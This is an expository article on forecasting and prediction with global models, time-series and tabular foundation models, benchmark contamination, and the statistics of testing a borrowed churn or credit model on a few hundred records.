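Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that a global model, which is fitted to all the series together, can make the same forecasts as any set of separate models, however different the series are. Forecasters had long assumed that a global model helps only when the series resemble one another. The result holds because a single rule can give each distinct history the forecast its separate model would have given. Identical histories get identical forecasts from their separate models, because the same method is fitted to the same numbers.

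Customers with the same recorded facts may behave differently at two firms. A sales history carries more information about where it came from than a customer record does, provided the model reads enough of it. A swimwear shop in Oslo and one in Sydney might have the same sales for three months, one heading into summer and the other out of it. A model that reads only those three months must give both shops the same forecast, but one that reads 13 months can tell them apart.

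The proof shows only that a good shared rule exists. To compare how well the two approaches cope with new data, Montero-Manso and Hyndman used a bound on forecasting error. For K series, each worth N independent observations, and errors between 0 and 1,

error on new data < error on past data + √((log R + log(2/δ)) / 2NK),

with probability 1 − δ. R is the number of different rules, or combinations of rules, that the method could end up choosing. A computer stores each parameter as one of about 2⁶⁴ values, so log R grows in proportion to the total number of parameters. With separate models that total rises with every series added, and with a global model it stays the same.

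One of Montero-Manso and Hyndman's datasets, from a 1982 forecasting competition, has 617 monthly series. Fitting a separate ARIMA model to each series takes about 1,600 parameters in total, or 2.6 per series. A global model could therefore have 1,600 parameters, far more than any of the separate models, and still have the same guarantee. Their global model forecast each month as a weighted sum of the previous 25 months, so it had 25 parameters. If each series is worth 100 independent observations, the last term of the bound is about 0.76 for the separate models and 0.095 for the global one. The global model forecast more accurately than all the standard separate methods they tried.

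By the same count, a global model with 25 parameters is simpler than separate ARIMA models once there are about ten series. A shop with three products has too few series of its own to reach that point, but a shop with 50 has enough.

The global model did well partly because it could learn the yearly pattern. Montero-Manso and Hyndman estimate that fitting a long-memory model to a single series would take 10 to 100 times as many observations as the model has weights, so 25 monthly weights would need at least 20 years of sales. A shared model can learn the weights from other series, and on the 617 series its accuracy improved by almost 30% when it used 13 months of past sales instead of 12. But a shop that opened six months ago has no sales from a year ago to feed into such a model.

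Their other experiments support overfitting as the explanation. On several competition datasets, separate models fitted past data better than global ones but did worse on new data. Randomly splitting one large dataset into ten groups and fitting a global model to each improved the forecasts. The series within each group were no more alike than those in the whole dataset, so the gain must have come from having more parameters.

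The researchers tried every possible memory length and compared the errors on the test data. This makes the best global models look slightly better than they would in practice, because a firm has to choose the length beforehand. The bound also applies only to the average over all series. For a single series, a separate model of the same kind has the better guarantee, because it doesn't have to fit the others too. A small shop whose 20 series join a pool of 100,000 therefore has no guarantee that the shared model suits it.

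### The M4 and M5 competitions

Entrants in the M competitions, run by the forecaster Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, forecast series whose later values the organisers hold back. M4 used 100,000 series from many fields. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the winner was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods, and 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined methods. The winning entry, described in Smyl (2020), *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, mixed exponential smoothing of each series with a neural network. INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* reports that entries using machine learning alone did worse than standard statistical methods.

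Two years later, in M5, pure machine learning won. The data were Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores from January 2011 to June 2016, with prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could use food benefits (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The 5,507 teams had to forecast each product's sales in each store for the next 28 days. The organisers also added up the forecasts at 11 broader levels, such as a whole store, a state or the entire company, for a total of 42,840 series.

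The score for a series is

√(average squared forecast error ÷ average squared change from one day to the next in the past).

If sales typically change by four units a day and the forecasts typically miss by two, the score is 0.5. The organisers weighted each series by its sales in dollars and gave all 12 levels equal weight. The table compares the winner with three simple methods. The simple methods' scores are calculated from the percentage differences that Makridakis and colleagues report. Croston's method is designed for products that sell only now and then.

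| Method | Whole company | One store | One product in one store | Average of 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Croston's method | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Winning entry | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, beat exponential smoothing by 22.4% and the seasonal naive forecast by 39%. Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat exponential smoothing. All of the top 50 entries used models trained on multiple series, mostly boosted trees.

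For a small shop, the third column of scores matters most, because the shop orders individual products. At that level, the winner's lead over exponential smoothing was only about 3%, and the top 50 entries averaged about the same lead. Much of the error there comes from random variation. If a product's daily sales varied at random around a constant average, a forecaster who knew that average exactly would still score 0.71, because the difference between two random days has twice the variance of one day. Totals are easier to forecast because the random variation partly cancels and the weekly pattern is clearer, so a shop would gain more from a better model when planning staff or cash than when ordering stock.

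The weighting also influenced the best entries, many of which concentrated on expensive products that sell fast. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, the runner-up ranked below exponential smoothing.

The M5 competition gives little evidence about borrowing from other firms, since all its data came from Walmart. Most of the leading entries didn't pool data across stores either. The winner trained 220 models, each on one store or part of one store's range, and averaged six of them for every forecast. The second and fourth entries also trained their boosted trees separately for each store. The gains came mostly from learning across products within a store. A single shop can do this too, but a shop with 200 products and one year of records has only 73,000 daily sales figures, compared with up to 5.9 million for a Walmart store.

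Makridakis and colleagues mention that the winners of an earlier contest, to forecast restaurant visitors, had based their models on the same kind of boosted trees. Restaurants are closer to small firms than Walmart is, but the paper gives no margin over simple methods for that contest.

### More weeks or more products

Amazon has both very many products and long sales records, so it can show which of the two improves forecasts. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured how its forecast errors changed with the number of products (N) and with the number of periods for which a product had been on sale (T). In theory the relative error should fall in line with

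1/√N + 1/√T,

so each extra product or week helps less than the one before. They found that forecasts improved as products built up longer histories, but that adding products made almost no difference.

The formula gives one reason to be careful in applying this to a small firm. Leaving out the constants, a retailer with 100 products and 25 weeks of sales has a sum of 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. With 10,000 products the sum falls to 0.21, and with a million it falls only to 0.201. Amazon may already have so many products that adding more can't help, while a shop with 100 products still has something to gain. In every case, though, the 0.20 from having 25 weeks of sales falls only as more weeks accumulate. With 100 weeks and the original 100 products, the sum is 0.20.

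A firm with a short sales history therefore shouldn't expect to make up for the missing weeks by adding products. Sales data from outside the firm can teach a model what a typical week or December looks like, but only the shop's own sales can show how much its customers buy. That is a reason to record daily sales of each product, along with prices and promotions, even before the firm has a use for a forecast.

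### Models pretrained on many series

Time-series foundation models take the global approach much further. Their developers pretrain a neural network on a very large collection of series from many fields. The network can then continue a new series without any change to its weights, as a language model continues a text. Amazon built Chronos on this analogy. According to TS-Arena, a public leaderboard, Chronos divides the possible values of a series into a fixed vocabulary and learns to predict the next "word".

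For a small firm, convenience may matter as much as accuracy. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, considers convenience the real change, because an organisation without a statistician can now get forecasts for all its series from one ready-made model. Some of the models are also small. IBM's FlowState has about two million weights, few enough to run on an ordinary computer, while t0-beta, another recent model, has 256 million.

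Most of these models predict a range instead of a single number, which suits decisions about stock. Researchers score the range with the quantile loss. Suppose a shop wants enough stock to meet demand on 90% of days, and the model predicts that this takes 10 units. If customers want 12, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if they want 8, it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The loss for a forecast that is too low is therefore nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount.

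The models are usually compared on GIFT-Eval, a Salesforce benchmark with 23 test datasets from seven fields. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reviews results in which three zero-shot models each had a lower quantile loss than every statistical method and purpose-trained neural network listed. *t0* (2026) reports that t0-beta ranked third among the zero-shot models compared, both on GIFT-Eval and on a second benchmark, fev-bench. IBM Research reports that, among models whose training data has no known overlap with the test data, its FlowState-r1.1 ranked first on GIFT-Eval for single-number forecasts and its PatchTST-FM-r1 ranked first for ranges.

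PatchTST-FM is a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with no changes for forecasting. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, the model was trained entirely on public data and matched or beat the leading specialised models on two benchmarks. Specialised designs therefore seem to matter less than the training data and how carefully the model is trained.

Researchers still disagree about how these models compare with a good model built for the task. In September 2026, *t0* stated that the best of them beat tuned, purpose-built models on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, published the same month, cites benchmarks on which they were competitive with such models but no better. Part of the disagreement comes from doubts about the public benchmarks.

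### When the test data were in the training data

A zero-shot test is informative only if the model was not trained on the test series. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets. Only 6%, about 24, had not been used to train any of the models. The overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and shorten datasets when they pass them on. For example, one model's training data includes solar power readings for all American states, while the GIFT-Eval benchmark includes only the Alabama readings from the same collection, at different time intervals. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which such overlaps improved test scores by more than 50%.

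Test results can also be misleading if the model's training data covers the test period. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 can "forecast" the same fall in American shares because it has learned the shape of that crash. Likewise, a model trained on one supermarket chain's sales for March 2020 would have an unfair advantage in forecasting another chain's sales for that month.

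Researchers have several ways to guard against these leaks. GIFT-Eval comes with a separate collection of about 230 billion data points that developers can use for pretraining. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability* tests six models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM, Moirai-2.0 and Toto, on newly collected data. Entrants in the M6 competition had to forecast asset prices that didn't exist yet, which rules out both kinds of leak. Meyer and colleagues also point out that the choice of test data matters. They cite a study in which 46% of the models compared could be made to look like the best by choosing four convenient datasets.

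In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025), Olivares, Wolff and colleagues at Amazon trained their own networks to avoid direct overlap between training and test data. They used 1.58 billion unpublished retail series, plus artificial ones, and tested on 15 datasets from earlier competitions. Well-tuned statistical methods beat the best zero-shot networks by 8.2% on a measure of the whole predicted range and by 20% on single-number forecasts. The researchers report that the statistical methods won on 11 of the 15 datasets, but their table of scores shows one of the pretrained networks slightly ahead on six.

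They also tested an early version of Google's TimesFM, whose training data included M4. On M4's monthly, quarterly and yearly series, its error was 21% to 31% below that of the best statistical method. On the three tourism datasets, its error was lower on one and higher on two. Training on M4 could explain much of the difference between the M4 and tourism results, although the tourism series also differ from M4 in other ways.

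Models have improved since that comparison, and those at the top of GIFT-Eval are not the ones that Olivares and colleagues trained. A shop can largely avoid the problem by testing on its own sales. Developers are unlikely to have trained on its unpublished records, and if it tests only on weeks after the model's release, the model can't have learned about shared events in those weeks either.

### Rare sales, promotions and new products

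Zero-shot models are more likely to disappoint on some retail series, such as those for products that sell on only a few days a month. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability* cites earlier work in which pretrained models did worse than statistical methods on irregular series. Not all shared models have this weakness. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that simple global models, trained on the same collection they had to forecast, beat separate models by a wide margin on two collections with many zeros: monthly sales of 2,674 car parts and weekly profits on 115,704 products from a retailer. Unusually, the models that read only a short stretch of history did best, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

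Promotions cause a different problem. Most foundation models read only one series, as *t0* points out, so when a shop halves a price and sales jump, the model's input includes the jump but not the price cut. Chronos-2 and t0-beta also accept extra information such as prices and promotions, called covariates, and t0-beta had its largest leads on tasks that supply them. In M5, adding promotions and special events to one version of exponential smoothing improved its forecasts by 25.5% for the company's total sales and 5.7% on average, but made them 0.2% worse for single products in single stores. The extra information in that test was fairly crude, and a shop that runs its own discounts knows much more about each of them.

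Before a product's first sale, a zero-shot model has no sales history to forecast from, though developers often recommend these models for new products because a separate model has almost nothing to learn from. The forecast must then come from covariates or similar products, and the shop's owner may know better than the model which older product the new one resembles. After a few weeks of sales, the zero-shot model can start to help, and its advantage over a separate model is probably largest at that point.

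Fine-tuning on the target's own series might help with all three problems. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that it consistently improved on zero-shot forecasts across varied datasets. But a shop with 50 short series has less to tune on, and on the payment platform pretraining helped least when one of the businesses had the fewest labels. For retail, *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained model on the M5 data, so the target is again Walmart. Neither that experiment nor the M5 competition compares a pretrained model with a seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing for a small retailer. Hyndman advises organisations to run that comparison on their own data, starting from several past dates, and to tune the statistical methods properly. He adds that statistical methods are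 fast, cheap and easy to explain, so a slightly more accurate foundation model may not be worth running.

### Retail series or series of every kind

There is only indirect evidence on whether a model pretrained on retail sales suits a shop better than one pretrained on electricity use, weather and traffic. Olivares and colleagues added artificial series, made from smooth waves, trends and random curves, to their retail data. This cut one network's error by 7%, and three other networks improved by about as much. The 1.58 billion retail series had evidently left out patterns that the tests required. But the test series came from tourism, industry and other fields, so varied training data had an obvious advantage. Retail data alone might have been enough to forecast a shop's own sales.

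Montero-Manso and Hyndman's results suggest that a varied collection works best when the model has information about the kind of series it is forecasting. When all 100,000 M4 series were pooled, from hourly to yearly, global models that used only the last 12 values did worse than models fitted to each series separately. Training one global model per frequency helped a lot. A neural network trained on all the series, and also given the frequency and other features of each, did better still and beat all the methods that fitted series separately. Hourly and yearly series with the same last 12 values may need quite different forecasts, much as a discount can mean different things at two firms. The network could use the extra features to distinguish such series while still learning from all of them.

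## Models pretrained on synthetic tables, used on a firm's own records

Olivares and colleagues improved their forecasting networks by adding artificial series to real retail sales data. Some models for ordinary tables, such as lists of customers or loans, learn only from artificial data. Their developers pretrain a network on millions of tables that a program generates at random, so the training data include no organisation's records.

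Most models pretrained on synthetic tables are tabular foundation models, which predict on a new table by reading its labelled rows as input. The coffee firm would give the model the records of its 400 past customers, including whether each one left, along with the records of its current customers. The model would then return the probability that each current customer will leave, without the firm having to train anything.

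### Learning to fill in hidden outcomes

The usual design is a prior-data fitted network. Müller and colleagues set out the idea in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), and Hollmann and colleagues built the first version for tables, TabPFN, a year later, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*.

Pretraining starts with a program that draws a random rule for producing data. In a typical rule, each column depends on a few other columns plus random noise, much as a customer's spending might depend on income and household size. The program uses the rule to make a table of, say, 500 rows, picks one column as the outcome and hides that outcome in 100 of the rows. The network predicts the 100 hidden outcomes using the 400 visible ones, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve such predictions. The program then draws a new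 rule, and the process repeats over millions of tables. Because the rule keeps changing, memorising any one rule doesn't help, and the network has to become good at working out a rule from labelled rows.

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. The firm's labelled customers replace the 400 visible rows, and its current customers replace the 100 hidden ones. This counts as zero-shot use, but the firm still has to supply outcomes for the labelled customers.

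The quantity that training minimises is

loss(θ) = average of −log q_θ(y\* | x\*, D),

where D stands for the visible rows, x\* for the facts in a row with a hidden outcome, y\* for that outcome, and q_θ for the probability that a network with weights θ gives it. The average runs over all the random tables. A network that gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 loses 2.30.

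A small example shows why this leads to a Bayesian prediction, one that combines earlier expectations with new evidence in the right proportions. Suppose the program has only two rules and picks each half of the time. Under one, 50% of customers who complain leave, and under the other, 10% do. The visible rows contain three customers who complained, two of whom left. This happens in 37.5% of tables under the first rule and 2.7% under the second, so 93% of the tables with this result follow the first rule. Across all tables with this result, a fourth customer who complained leaves about 47% of the time (0.93 × 50% + 0.07 × 10%).

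On these tables, the average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the network predicts 47%. Predicting the visible rate of two in three gives a loss of 0.77. Bayes' theorem also gives 47%, so a network that minimises the loss reaches the same answer without doing the calculation. As in partial pooling, the prediction lies between the firm's own rate and the usual rate elsewhere, but here "elsewhere" is a collection of invented tables.

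The match is exact only with unlimited tables, a large enough network and successful training, and it holds only for firms whose records resemble the invented tables. If 100 out of 100 complaining customers had left, a network trained on these two rules would still predict 50%, because neither rule gives a higher rate. In practice, developers use a much wider range of rules and keep widening it. TabICL's developers, for example, added rules built from decision trees, which produce sudden jumps at particular values. TabICL is a rival to TabPFN.

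Newer models can also handle far more rows. The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, because its computation grew with the square of the number of rows. TabICL compresses each row into a short list of numbers before comparing rows. TabPFN-3, which adopted this approach in 2026, can handle a million rows.

### The credit-risk comparison

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* tests these models on lenders' data. It compares 33 methods for predicting who defaults, on 14 datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 loans or accounts. It also compares 27 methods for predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender loses, on seven datasets. The researchers tuned the conventional methods separately for each dataset and ran the foundation models on default settings. The table gives average scores, where R² is the share of the variation in losses that the predictions account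 for.

| Method | AUROC for default | R² for loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.757 | 0.531 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| Mitra | 0.723 | 0.166 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| TabPFN, first version | 0.703 | – |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 default datasets and six of the seven loss datasets. Its lead on defaults is small. A Bayesian comparison gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal. Pretraining on synthetic tables doesn't guarantee a good model, since Mitra and the first TabPFN were also pretrained this way and did about as badly as logistic regression or worse. Their limits of 10,000 and 1,000 rows, respectively, may partly explain this.

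The researchers then cut the larger datasets down to see what happens with fewer records.

| Sample | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | AUROC for default | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| 30,000 loans | AUROC for default | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| 130 defaulted loans | R² for loss | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.325 |
| 4,600 defaulted loans | R² for loss | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.550 |

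Logistic regression reached 0.673 with 750 loans, and linear regression reached 0.169 with 130 defaulted loans. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost for defaults shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 as the sample grew, but CatBoost did not catch up at any sample size tested.

This is good evidence for a lender with several hundred loans but weaker evidence for the coffee firm. A fifth of each sample was held out for testing, so with 750 loans the models learned from at most 600. At the datasets' average default rate, about 118 of those would have defaulted, roughly three times the coffee firm's 40 leavers. At the smallest sample sizes, the results for predicting defaults were too noisy to rank the methods. The researchers also switched off tuning here, which may have held back CatBoost and the regressions most when data were scarce.

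A second experiment made defaults rarer by deleting defaulters from six large datasets. At a 15% default rate, TabPFN-3 had an AUROC of 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. At 0.25%, the scores were 0.718, 0.683 and 0.689, so CatBoost's boosted trees fell below logistic regression, while TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both by about 0.03. In the smallest of the six datasets, that rate leaves about 59 defaulters among more than 23,000 accounts. A small credit union has few loans as well as few defaulters, and this experiment didn't test that combination.

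TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but put the average default rate too low on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. At the datasets' average default rate, 221 of 1,000 loans would default, and TabPFN-3 would typically predict about 207. TabICLv2 put the rate too low on 13 datasets, with an average error of 0.68 points. CatBoost put it too high, by 1.27 points. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average, because fitting it forces its average prediction to equal the default rate in the training data. A lender that only ranks applicants can ignore these errors, but one that sets aside money for losses has to recalibrate the predictions first.

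Seven of the 21 datasets were proprietary, so this is an independent test on company records. Among the loss datasets, TabPFN-3 had its largest relative gains in R² over CatBoost, 49.5% and 15.8%, on the two smallest proprietary ones, which had 594 and 762 defaulted loans. On the largest, with 58,862 defaulted loans, CatBoost was ahead by 2.9%. Relative differences look larger when the scores are low, but TabPFN-3's advantage on the smaller datasets is consistent with the experiment with smaller samples.

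A model trained only on synthetic tables also can't have seen the test data during training. Many forecasting results are hard to trust because the model may have. Developers can still favour design choices that happen to score well on public datasets.

### Ninety-four biomedical datasets

Results on other kinds of data are less clear-cut. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 datasets covering health records, drug discovery, genetics and related fields. Foundation models were the strongest family, and at least one was among the five best models on 88 of the datasets. But the top ten models, which also included ordinary neural networks and boosted trees, did not differ significantly.

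The average ranks show how mixed the results were. Among the 21 models that could run every type of task, a model placed at random would average rank 11. TabICLv2 had the best average, 8.0, while CatBoost averaged 9.1 and a regression with shrinkage averaged 11.2. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 but not TabPFN-3, so the newest generation might have stood out more. Some of them helped build iLTM, one of the models tested, which came seventh.

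Simple methods came closer to the foundation models on datasets with more columns per row. The coffee firm, with ten facts for each of 400 customers, has far fewer columns per row than genetic datasets, which often have thousands of columns and few patients. TabICLv2 had the highest rating on classification tasks with fewer rows and columns than the median dataset, a group that isn't limited to datasets with a few hundred rows.

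Foundation models were also slow to score new rows. Typical times for 1,000 rows were 24 seconds for TabICLv2 and 71 seconds for TabPFN-2.5, compared with 0.02 seconds for one kind of boosted trees. The delay would matter to a payment platform, but hardly matters to a firm that scores its customers once a month.

### The TabArena ranking and what it leaves out

Developers mostly compare their models on TabArena, a public benchmark that keeps adding new methods. It has 51 datasets, 29 of them with fewer than 10,000 rows (*TabAbax*, 2026). Business and finance tasks are the most common (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026).

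*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), a September report from the model's developer, ranks the model first of 89 methods on TabArena. Every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model on default settings or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM, a rival foundation model, by 84 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons. Two weeks later NVIDIA (2026) released Kumo Tabular and claimed a new best trade-off between accuracy and compute, so the top of the ranking may change.

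TabArena splits each dataset at random into training and test rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) uses fraud detection to show when this is appropriate. An investigator looking for fraud among past payments can test a model on a random sample of them. A firm that wants to stop fraud in new payments has to test on payments made after those in the training data, because a random split would let the model learn from payments made later than the ones it is tested on. The coffee firm also has to test on later data, since it always predicts for customers whose year isn't over.

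The same paper introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The three foundation models it tests did best on small tables and random splits. They were competitive on later periods when the table had up to 100,000 rows, but conventional methods did better on unseen groups and very large tables.

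Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned neural networks do better on unseen groups, later periods and large tables. When large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods on unseen groups and later periods. Some of BeyondArena's creators work for Prior Labs. In its test on unseen groups, the company also departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure by giving TabPFN the label that identifies each group.

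A model that does well on later periods can still predict poorly after a change that the firm's labelled rows don't show, such as the new offer at the online retailer that Duan and colleagues studied. Replacing old rows with newer ones takes no retraining, but it leaves the model fewer leavers to learn from.

Both benchmarks also use tables where everything about a case is in one row. A firm usually keeps customers in one table, orders in a second and complaints in a third. Someone has to decide how to summarise the orders and complaints for each customer, and a poor summary can lose more accuracy than a better model gains. Prior Labs has built an extension for linked tables, TabPFN-Rel, and reports that it ranks first on RelArena, a separate benchmark with 21 such tasks. BeyondArena also excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, so the very smallest firms can't rely on it for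 guidance.

### Whether real tables add anything

Real tables might contain patterns that synthetic ones lack. The cleanest test of this compares TabPFNv2, which was pretrained on synthetic tables, with Real-TabPFN, the same model trained further on 71 real tables from public collections. In the credit-risk comparison, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.7393 and 0.7395, so the real tables made almost no difference. They didn't help even on a vehicle-loan dataset that was among the 71.

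TabDPT was trained on 123 tables, all of them real. It scored 0.749 for defaults, better than TabPFNv2 but worse than the newest models trained on synthetic tables. On the biomedical datasets, TabDPT had the highest average score, while TabPFN-2.5 ranked slightly but not significantly higher with real-data training than without it. Unlike the others, TabDPT also looks up the most similar labelled rows for each prediction, so its results can't be attributed to real data alone.

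These collections hold public datasets on many subjects. SAP, whose software many companies use to manage orders, invoices and stock, announced a model for business records, SAP-RPT-1, in November 2025. It was trained on about 3.1 million real tables from many fields, and it also uses the words in a table. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) describes how the open version converts every column to text to preserve its meaning. In principle, a column called "days overdue" could then give the model some information before it sees any outcomes, which a table of bare numbers can't do.

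*Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (Lal, 2026) compares the open version with tuned boosted trees. Lal works at Microsoft, not SAP. The table gives AUROCs for one task, spotting faulty records, with different numbers of labelled rows.

| Labelled rows | SAP-RPT-1 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| 500 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
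| 2,048 | 0.912 | 0.948 |

The trees scored higher at every size, including 100 and 500 rows, though the gap was smallest where there was least data. Lal recommends SAP-RPT-1 for tasks with fewer than 500 labelled rows, but the reason to use it there is the time it saves. Because computer memory was limited, Lal gave the model at most 2,048 rows and averaged four predictions, half as many as in the setup that *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* describes.

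The test also can't show how much pretraining on real business tables helps. SAP's customers keep their records confidential, so Lal generated data that imitate the structure of SAP's tables. The generator sets the link between payment terms and late payment in these data, so a model that had learned the real link from real companies would gain nothing from it. Lal also didn't test TabPFN or any other model pretrained on synthetic tables. The result therefore provides some evidence about SAP-RPT-1's speed and ease of use, but little about how well it works on real firms' records.

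SAP now owns models of both kinds. Stan (2026) reported in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* that SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July 2026 and is putting more than €1 billion into the business over four years. SAP (2026) offers its customers TabPFN-3.5 Plus, a commercial version, for predicting outcomes such as late payments and customer loss. It calls the model the most accurate and scalable of its kind, based on the TabArena and BeyondArena benchmarks. Neither benchmark measures results in customers' own systems. Tredger (2026) reported in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI adoption* that SAP also presented a newer tabular model of its own in October.

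### What the firm still has to supply

A network trained on invented tables can learn what tends to be true of tables in general, for example that a few columns usually matter more than the rest, or that a pattern in three rows is probably chance. It learns nothing about coffee or why people cancel subscriptions. Without any labelled rows, the network trained on two rules would give every complaining customer of every firm a 30% chance of leaving, the average of 50% and 10%.

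A network trained on invented tables has one advantage over a model pooled from other subscription firms. The pooled model might get the link between discounts and leaving backwards for the coffee firm, while the network takes the direction of that link from the firm's own customers. But if chance has reversed the pattern among the firm's 40 leavers, the network has learned nothing about the trade that could correct it. Data from similar firms could help in that case, if those firms really are similar.

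Developers could try pretraining a model on synthetic tables that look like one trade's records. The credit-risk researchers propose comparing general pretraining with pretraining specific to lending. They warn that lending-specific pretraining could carry over old biases, or definitions of default that don't apply elsewhere.

The learning curves give a rough idea of how much pretraining helps compared with a firm's own outcomes. With 750 loans, using TabPFN-3 instead of logistic regression raised AUROC by 0.027. Giving TabPFN-3 30,000 loans from the same lenders, rather than 750, raised its AUROC by 0.063. That larger gain came entirely from local records, but a small firm would need decades to collect enough loans to get all of it.

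A vendor may also replace the network's weights or the software around them, and the same 400 customers would then get different probabilities from unchanged records. The researchers therefore advise lenders to record which version they use and to decide in advance which changes call for a new check on their own loans.

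## How to test a borrowed model on a few hundred records

Before relying on a borrowed model, the coffee firm can test it on all 400 past customers, including the 40 who left, because the model learned from none of them. For each customer, the firm should enter only the facts it had on the day it would have wanted the prediction. A complaint made while cancelling, for example, would reveal that the customer left.

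To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model gives every customer one of three probabilities.

| Predicted chance of leaving | Customers | Predicted departures | Actual departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 |
| 15% | 120 | 18 | 12 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 22 |
| All | 400 | 60 | 40 |

### How precise the ranking score is

The 40 leavers and 360 stayers make 14,400 leaver-stayer pairs. The model gives the leaver the higher probability in 8,972 of them and gives both people the same probability in 3,736. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.75.

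A different 400 customers would have given a different figure. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, which is roughly how far such a figure typically lies from the true value. For an AUROC of A, with e leavers and m stayers, it is

√{[A(1 − A) + (e − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (e × m)}.

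Q₁ is the chance that two random leavers both rank above a random stayer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random leaver ranks above two random stayers. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), which here gives 0.600 and 0.643. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.19, 1.46 and 28.85. Dividing their sum by 14,400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.046, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.84.

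The number of leavers limits the precision. Ten times as many stayers would lower the standard error only to 0.045, while four times as many leavers and stayers would halve it to 0.023.

Suppose a second model scores 0.78. If the firm had tested each model on a separate group of 400 customers, the standard error of the difference would be 0.064, twice the gap between the scores. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, with separate samples, it takes 565 positive and 565 negative cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an AUROC of 0.75 and one of 0.80.

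Testing both models on the same customers helps, because an unusual group of leavers tends to raise or lower both scores together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes account of this through the correlation r between the two AUROCs. The standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gap of 0.03 |
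|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate customers) | 0.064 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | −0.06 to 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, the firm can't tell which model is better. It would need about 140 leavers among 1,400 customers to barely distinguish an observed gap of 0.03 from zero. Until then, it can reasonably choose the cheaper or simpler model.

### Correcting the level

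Forty departures are enough to show that the model's probabilities are too high. The ratio of observed to expected departures is 40/60, or 0.67. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm as √((1 − rate)/events). This works out to √(0.9/40), or 0.15, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.50 to 0.89. The interval excludes 1, and a well-calibrated model would have a ratio near 1.

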